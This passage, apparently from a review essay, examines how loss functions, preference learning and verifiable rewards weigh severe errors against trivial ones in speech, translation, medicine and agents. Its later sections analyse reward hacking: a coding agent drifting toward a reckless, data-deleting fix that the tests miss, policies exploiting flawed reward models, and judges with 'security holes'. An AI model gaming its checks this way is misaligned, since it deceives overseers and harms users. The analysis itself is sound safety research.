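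Whisper still has the problem too. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced such errors by more than 80% without making ordinary speech recognition less accurate, so a developer watching only the accuracy score would hardly have noticed the difference.

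*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy scores with judgments of harm. Two clinicians read 298 mistranscribed remarks by patients and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" gives the same word error rate as leaving out "some," because each gets one word in five wrong. Word error rate tracked the clinicians' judgments only weakly. Measures that compare meaning did better, but none was reliable.

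The clinicians agreed on 79% of cases before discussing them, and they mostly disagreed over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact. The study shows a weakness in the scoring, but its transcripts came from commercial systems made by Google and Deepgram, so it can't show whether a training objective caused the errors.

### Severity scores in translation

Translation researchers have gone further in scoring errors by severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 1,418 passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each passage had ten translations, two or three of them by people, and three translators rated each one. A major error, such as a change of meaning, added 5 points. A minor error added 1 point, or 0.1 if it was only punctuation, and a passage too garbled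 to analyze scored 25. The table shows the average points per passage, where lower is better.

| Translation | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, best human | 2.71 | 0.74 |
| Chinese to English, best machine | 4.26 | 0.79 |
| Chinese to English, worst machine | 5.08 | 0.79 |
| English to German, best human | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| English to German, best machine | 0.94 | 1.14 |
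| English to German, worst machine | 1.73 | 1.32 |

In Chinese-to-English translation, people and machines were nearly equal on minor errors, and almost all of the difference between them came from major ones. In English-to-German translation, the best machine received about twice as many error points as the best human for minor errors and about four times as many for major ones. Crowd workers who gave each passage a single overall score missed much of this. For Chinese to English, they rated one of the two human translations below most of the machine translations.

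We would expect this pattern if training had removed small mismatches more thoroughly than serious ones, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Translation systems of that period learned mainly by predicting the tokens of human translations, but their developers also added synthetic data and other refinements. Major errors may also be harder to avoid. Human translators made them too, so even an exact imitation of their work would contain some.

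Freitag and colleagues set the weight of a major error at 5 points because it gave stable rankings while still separating the systems, not because it estimated harm. They left out a "critical" category because what counts as critical often depends on the context. A mistranslated dose would therefore receive the same penalty as a badly ungrammatical sentence. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), this kind of scoring has become the standard in an annual contest for automatic translation metrics. Agreement between pairs of raters was moderate, at 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English.

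### Harm in medical advice

Medical studies can grade an error's severity by what might happen to the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions, 4,249 across the test, by how much good or harm each could do. An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave it that grade.

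Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Generalist doctors scored lower than many of the systems on the same cases, even when they had an AI assistant.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An omission leaves no false word for a reader to notice. It may affect the token loss at only one position, where the model ends its answer and a specialist would have gone on to another recommendation. Strict grading may explain some of these omissions, because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

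Two systems with similar accuracy can differ in how much harm they do. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) separates potentially harmful recommendations from those that only burden patients or clinics with unnecessary care. Most of the models it tested were about as accurate as doctors on the original cases. The doctors kept both harm and burden low, but the models often did not, particularly after the researchers changed superficial details of a case. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, recommended less unnecessary care than several others but posed a substantially greater risk of harm under some of these changes.

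Harm rates also depend heavily on how researchers choose the cases. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a clinical panel found that 34 of 89 answers (38.2%) were wrong, incorporated false information and could cause serious harm. The researchers had planted that information in the questions, so the rate does not describe ordinary use. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 hospital visits contained inventions and omissions, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

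*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Hallucination rates in those studies ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

None of these medical results can be traced to next-token prediction alone, because most of the models are commercial or publicly released assistants whose developers trained them further on human preferences, by reinforcement learning or in other ways. That later training may have removed some severe errors and added others.

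### Whether a lower loss means fewer severe errors

Lowering the loss far enough must reduce severe errors, because every wrong dose adds to it. If the excess loss at dose digits falls from 0.020 to 0.002 nats, the chance of a wrong digit falls from 2% to 0.2%. But the average loss over all text is a poor measure of dose errors. If one token in 100,000 is a dose digit, the average excess would have to be below about 0.0000002 nats per token to guarantee that no more than 2% of doses are wrong. A synonym mismatch of 0.028 nats at one token in 100 would add more than a thousand times that much to the average.

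In practice, better prediction usually leads to fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get often-repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. More training text can repeat facts that had appeared only once. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding words to predict each word remembered facts better and made up fewer. When fewer facts appeared only once, their fine-tuned models learned faster, answered more accurately and hallucinated less. If severe errors are a fixed share of all false statements, they should become less common too, though none of these studies tested that.

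When Miao and Kearns continued ordinary training on the biographies, the model answered direct questions a little more accurately, but the share of false statements in its free writing stayed high. Repeating a small part of the training data cut that share by about 40% without lowering accuracy from its level when the repetition began. Ordinary training had therefore left many errors that the same model could have avoided.

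Speech recognition offers a clearer exception. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) played recordings without speech to two versions of Whisper. The small version invented text for 72.63% of them, and the much larger large-v3, which transcribes real speech more accurately, did so for 86.88%. The two versions also had different training data, so size may not be the cause. The rate for large-v3 is more than twice the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of recordings.

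Some errors will remain at any scale unless the model abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, points out that no model can find the answers to some questions. If nobody has published a person's birthday, even a larger model can only guess or say that it doesn't know.

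## Repricing errors in language model training

Larger models and more text reduce severe errors only as a side effect of reducing errors in general. If developers want a wrong dose to count for more than an unexpected synonym, they have to change what training rewards. They can weight some tokens more heavily in the log loss, ask people which of two answers is better, or reward answers that pass a check. All of these methods need information about which errors matter, and most published versions use information that has little to do with harm.

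### Weights from the model's own predictions

The simplest change multiplies each token's log loss by a weight:

weighted loss = −Σ w_t × ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

In an early example, Lin, Gou and colleagues (*Rho-1*, 2024) trained a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text, then scored every token in a larger collection by its excess loss, the loss under the model in training minus the loss under the reference model. They trained only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest scores. The idea is that a token with high loss under both models is probably noise, and the model has already learned a token with low loss under both. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained this way averaged 38.1% accuracy on math and science problems, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same collection.

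Excess loss measures how much the model can still learn from a token. Suppose a model gives the synonym "begin" a probability of 20% where writers use it 30% of the time, and gives the right digit of a dose 98%. If the reference model matches the writers on "begin" and gives the digit 99%, the excess loss is 0.41 nats wherever a writer chose "begin", about 40 times the 0.01 nats at the dose.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is one of several newer methods for fine-tuning. It weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who introduced DFT in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning gives too much weight to low-probability tokens, so the model overfits to them. On five math benchmarks, one small model averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT.

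For severe errors, this weighting can do the opposite of what is needed. The ordinary log loss pushes the model toward the human's token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Under DFT, the strength is p × (1 − p). If the model already gives the right dose a probability of 98%, the push is about 0.02 under either loss. If the model is confidently wrong and gives the right dose only 1%, the push is 0.99 under log loss but 0.0099 under DFT, about half the push DFT gives the model that is nearly always right.

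The effect of the weights also compounds, because they are computed from the model being trained. Suppose 30% of medical answers in the training data include a warning at a given point. If a model starts at that rate and fully fits the weighted data in each round, it will include the warning 16% of the time after one round, 7% after two and 3% after three. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DFT rapidly concentrates nearly all of the probability on the top token. *PriFT* (2026) found that weights computed from a frozen copy of the pretrained model worked better under every weighting rule it tested. Freezing the weights stops the compounding, but the frozen weights still measure how expected a token is.

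Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that expectedness is ambiguous because a token to which the model gives a low probability may be valuable new information or a mistake in the example. They also note that DFT and two similar methods, ProFit and EAFT, can strengthen or weaken the push toward the token in the example but cannot reverse it.

The paper's method, SCALE, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then adjusts how strongly the learned changes apply at each token, choosing the settings that make the model's predictions most certain. It beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points on math. But in the paper's simplified analysis of a choice between two answers, greater certainty helps only if the model already favors the right one. If the model favors a wrong dose, for example, the adjustment makes that dose more likely.

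Weights based on word statistics are even easier to obtain. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) uses TF-IDF, a standard search-engine measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document but appear in few others. With the usual formula, a drug name found in one document in 10,000 gets about 40 times the weight of a word found in 80% of documents. The word "not" is probably about that common, so it would get a low weight even though leaving it out can reverse a medical instruction.

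### Tokens and steps that decide the outcome

A better way to find important tokens is to change them and see what happens. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, start with math solutions that a model got right. They replace one token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution, and check the answer, then repeat this with its third choice. If both answers are wrong, they call the original token critical. One model averaged 59.2% on 11 benchmarks after fine-tuning on only the critical tokens, which were less than 12% of the total, compared with 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain for another model was only half a point.

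This method resembles the way SCRIM finds critical moments in a robot's movements, and it measures consequences. But it classifies a token as critical only if every alternative fails. In the summary about the landlord's deposit, suppose the alternatives to "kept" are "retained" and "returned." Because "retained" preserves the meaning, the method would classify the position as not critical and leave it out of training, even though "returned" would make the summary false.

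Researchers have applied similar ideas to agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search or programs they can run. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from an agent's failed attempts. A stronger model proposes five alternatives at each step, and a grader picks the steps where an alternative looks much better than what the agent did. The agent then takes the alternative and continues by itself. If it now succeeds, the step counts as critical, and training teaches the agent to prefer the successful action to the original one.

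With supervision on only 16% of steps, the agent's score on 103 research questions rose from 35.9% to 49.5%, or from about 37 correct answers to 51. Without the outcome check, the method produced six times as many training comparisons, but the agent scored only 43.6%.

Other agent methods define an important step differently. *AREX* (2026) gives extra training to steps where a research agent finds decisive evidence or abandons a wrong line of inquiry. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) maps the situations an agent has visited and gives more credit to steps that lead to bottlenecks, which many routes pass through. A login page might be a bottleneck. But few or no routes might pass through a page where the agent has just deleted someone's account, so this measure could rank that page as unimportant.

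All of these methods measure success at the task. An agent that fails to find an answer and an agent that sends a customer's records to the wrong address both count as failures. If an agent misdirects the records but still answers correctly, the attempt counts as a success.

### Weights that measure harm

A few methods do use a judgment of harm. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, continued a model's pretraining on text that included toxic Reddit posts. A classifier marked the toxic sentences. In one version, those sentences contributed nothing to the loss, though the model still read them as context for later tokens. In the other, each toxic token added

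−ln(1 − p)

to the loss, so the model was penalized for giving it a high probability. Both versions recognized toxic text better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and produced less of it.

This penalty directly discourages a particular output, which a weight on the human's token does not. But it needs a classifier that can recognize harmful text. That is feasible for insults, but much harder for a wrong dose, since the same digit is correct in another leaflet. Wrong labels also do damage, and the model got slightly worse when Wang and colleagues extended the penalty to sentences that were only possibly toxic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove whole topics instead, with medicine as their test case. This can keep a model from learning medicine, but doesn't make a dangerous medical error count for more than a trivial one.

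Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, weighted 32,000 medical questions and answers by the estimated seriousness of the patient's complaint. A classifier gave each complaint a probability of being non-critical, neutral or critical, and their best-performing formula was

weight = 0.5 × P(non-critical) + 1 × P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical)

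All ten models' overall scores improved, and one scored 66.9%, compared with 58.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and its probabilities hardly varied in the examples the paper prints. The classifier assigned a lump in the neck a 36% chance of being critical and a question about gum treatment 28%, so their weights were 1.02 and 0.96. If those examples are typical, it is hard to see how such similar weights could produce a nine-point gain. The paper also gives no separate score for critical cases, so it doesn't show that severe errors became rarer.

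The best direct test comes from air traffic control. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss each kind of information in an instruction. Altitudes, runways and aircraft callsigns received a weight of 1, conditions such as "after passing RIVER" received 0.5, and speeds received 0.4. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to extract this information from instructions, once with the ordinary log loss and once with extra weight on the more critical tokens.

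The model trained with the ordinary loss recovered every required action and detail in 39.6% of 500 test instructions, compared with 58.4% for the weighted version. The gap is about six times its sampling error, although Chang and colleagues compared the two losses on only one model. The weighted version also scored higher on a measure that treats all details equally (0.77 against 0.70), so in this case giving critical details more weight did not reduce overall accuracy. Conditions remained a weak point, and a pilot who misses "after passing RIVER" may climb too early.

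A second test used readbacks, where a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 readbacks, most with deliberate errors, and had models rate the risk of each on a four-level scale. They separately counted the cases where a model rated the risk too low.

| Model | Correct level, before fine-tuning | Correct level, after | Rated too low, before | Rated too low, after |
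|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 93.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 90.6% | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

Fine-tuning with severity weights made all three models far more accurate, but Llama appears to have underrated danger more often afterwards. Its figures aren't quite consistent, since 93.6% accuracy leaves at most 6.4% of ratings wrong. The two Qwen models underrated danger less often, but most of their remaining errors were ratings that were too low. For Qwen3-8B, the share of errors that were too low rose from about a quarter to almost nine-tenths.

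The weights in the loss depend on how serious the pilot's mistake really is, so a model can shift probability from "extreme" to "correct" without changing its loss on a critical mistake. Chang and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on readbacks, so the results don't show how much the weights contributed.

### Learning from comparisons

A person who compares two answers can take into account any difference that they notice, including one that no token weight describes. Stiennon and colleagues built their summarization method on such comparisons. They started with a model fine-tuned on human summaries, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each summary a score r. Its loss on each comparison was

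−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Finally, they trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning to maximize

r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where y is a whole summary, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. Averaged over the new model's own summaries, the second term is β times the reverse KL divergence from the original. It preserves some variety, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model learned to judge.

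The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons and monitored the raters closely. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, and 45% of its summaries received a perfect overall score, against 23% of the human ones. The models also transferred to news articles without further training.

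This was strong evidence that comparisons can improve on imitation, but weaker evidence about severe errors. The summaries improved on every quality the raters scored, including accuracy, but they improved most in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information they included. The main results don't include a count of invented facts or a rating of their harm. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had also learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of its advantage over imitation.

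### How much better one answer is

A comparison records which answer is better, but not by how much. The reward model infers the size of the difference from how often people agree. If a fraction p of raters prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when

r(preferred) − r(other) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose 99% of raters prefer a medical answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. Suppose also that only a few raters notice a wrong dose in another answer, so 60% prefer the correct version and the gap is only 0.41. If β is 1 and the original model made each error 2% of the time, the best policy under the KL penalty makes the spelling mistake 0.02% of the time and gives the wrong dose 1.3% of the time.

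Better raters would notice the wrong dose, but they wouldn't remove the problem. If 99% of experts reject the spelling mistake and 99% reject the wrong dose, both have a gap of 4.6. Comparing bad answers with each other, such as the misspelled answer with the one that has the wrong dose, can reveal their relative severity. Even then, near-unanimous agreement only shows that one is clearly worse, not whether it is ten or a million times worse.

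Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the missing information to DPO, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the answer's reward. Amini and colleagues require the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a margin Δ, so the loss is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other) − Δ)

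The margin grows with the difference between the answers' quality scores. Suppose the model already has a reward gap of 2 between two answers. Adding a margin of 4 makes the push to widen that gap about seven times as strong, raising it from 0.12 to 0.88.

In tests on controlling sentiment and toxicity, the method usually gave a better tradeoff between reward and distance from the original model than DPO did. On summarization, where people's quality scores set the margins, its summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did. These results are averages, and the method also depends on where the scores come from. Amini and colleagues mention a scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better." On that scale, a badly garbled answer and a lethal one could get the same rating, since a good answer would be "significantly better" than either.

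Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from Peking University, separates harm from helpfulness. Raters compare answers on each quality separately, and also say whether each answer is safe. Developers train a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harm, with costs above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The language model then learns to

maximize E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ a fixed limit

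During training, an adjustable weight on the danger score rises whenever the average score is above the limit. While the average remains above the limit, a dangerous answer can therefore no longer make up for its danger by being well written.

But the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the limit is zero, 95% of answers have a cost of −1, and the other 5% have a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, so the model passes even though one answer in 20 is harmful. A limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5% of answers, would reject this model because that average is 10. Developers would then need enough samples to see the worst answers, and the cost model would have to score them correctly. Its scores also come partly from comparisons, so there is the same problem of measuring how much worse one harm is than another.

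### Rewarding answers that pass a check

For math and programming, developers can replace human judgments with an automatic check. The model tries a problem many times and receives a reward of 1 when its final answer is correct or its program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. A wrong digit that spoils the answer therefore loses the reward, while using a synonym doesn't affect it. Unlike a model trained to imitate people, this model learns from the results of its own mistakes.

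When a long attempt fails, the reward doesn't show which step caused the failure. Li, Zeng and colleagues point out that methods that score whole attempts penalize reasonable steps in failed attempts and reinforce poor ones in successful attempts. One such method, which trains on comparisons between successful and failed attempts, improved their agent at first, but by the third round the agent was worse than the original.

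An error that the check can't detect receives no penalty. If the error doesn't affect the chance of passing, training doesn't push the model to make it more or less often. If it helps the model pass, training encourages it. Suppose a coding agent has two ways to fix a bug. The careful way passes the tests 90% of the time. The reckless way passes 95% of the time but sometimes deletes data that the tests don't cover. The agent initially chooses the reckless way 1% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the best policy under this objective chooses it about 60% of the time.

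A check can also treat the errors it detects too uniformly. If a wrong dose and "I don't know" both earn zero, the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in benchmarks. If a correct answer earns 1 point, developers could subtract 9 for a wrong one, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. For a dose, they might subtract 999, which raises the threshold to 99.9%. These penalties serve as the cost table from cost-sensitive learning. This approach works if the check is reliable and someone has decided which questions deserve the larger penalty.

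### When the model exploits the costs

A learned reward or cost is imperfect, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, even if they do so by mistake. Suppose a harmful answer has a 0.01% chance under the original model, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. With β = 1, the best policy gives that answer about 69% of the time, though its KL divergence from the original model is only about 5.7 nats. A model that only imitated the original would still give it 0.01% of the time. Increasing β would reduce the damage in this case, but a KL limit can't bound the average harm if that harm is heavy-tailed.

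The human judgments can also be flawed. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose model wrote summaries that the raters considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor. The raters favored summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the model copied heavily. Closer supervision of the raters was one of the main changes in their later project.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in an online exchange with Christiano about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training increasingly capable AI systems. In iterated amplification, a person works with the help of existing AI systems, and a new system learns from this team. It could learn by imitating the team's answers, or by reinforcement learning, with the team judging the new system's answers.

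Dai argued that if the judge has a security hole, meaning an input that makes it approve a bad answer, reinforcement learning with enough computing power will eventually find it and reward the model for using it. Dai thought the problems with imitation might be less serious and easier to solve. Researchers had reported that some systems trained on learned rewards didn't exploit them, but Dai suspected this was only because the training had used limited computation.

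Christiano replied that developers could keep the model close to an imitation of the judge's own behavior, or have the human work in a way the machine can copy, and thought both were tricky but possibly helpful. But Christiano mainly argued that developers have to fix the security holes anyway, because a competitive system will need to search through many possible actions for the one it rates highest. That search can find the same holes, even if the system learned entirely by imitation. In the example above, a system that draws 10,000 answers from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of drawing the harmful answer at least once. If it does, it will choose that answer.

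Dai answered that a search by the judge is likely to be safer than one built into training. The judge knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which ones to avoid generating. In reinforcement learning, designers have to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them everywhere. Christiano mostly hoped to make the judge more secure by having it break each question into smaller parts that are harder to exploit. Dai worried that dividing up the questions could introduce new flaws.
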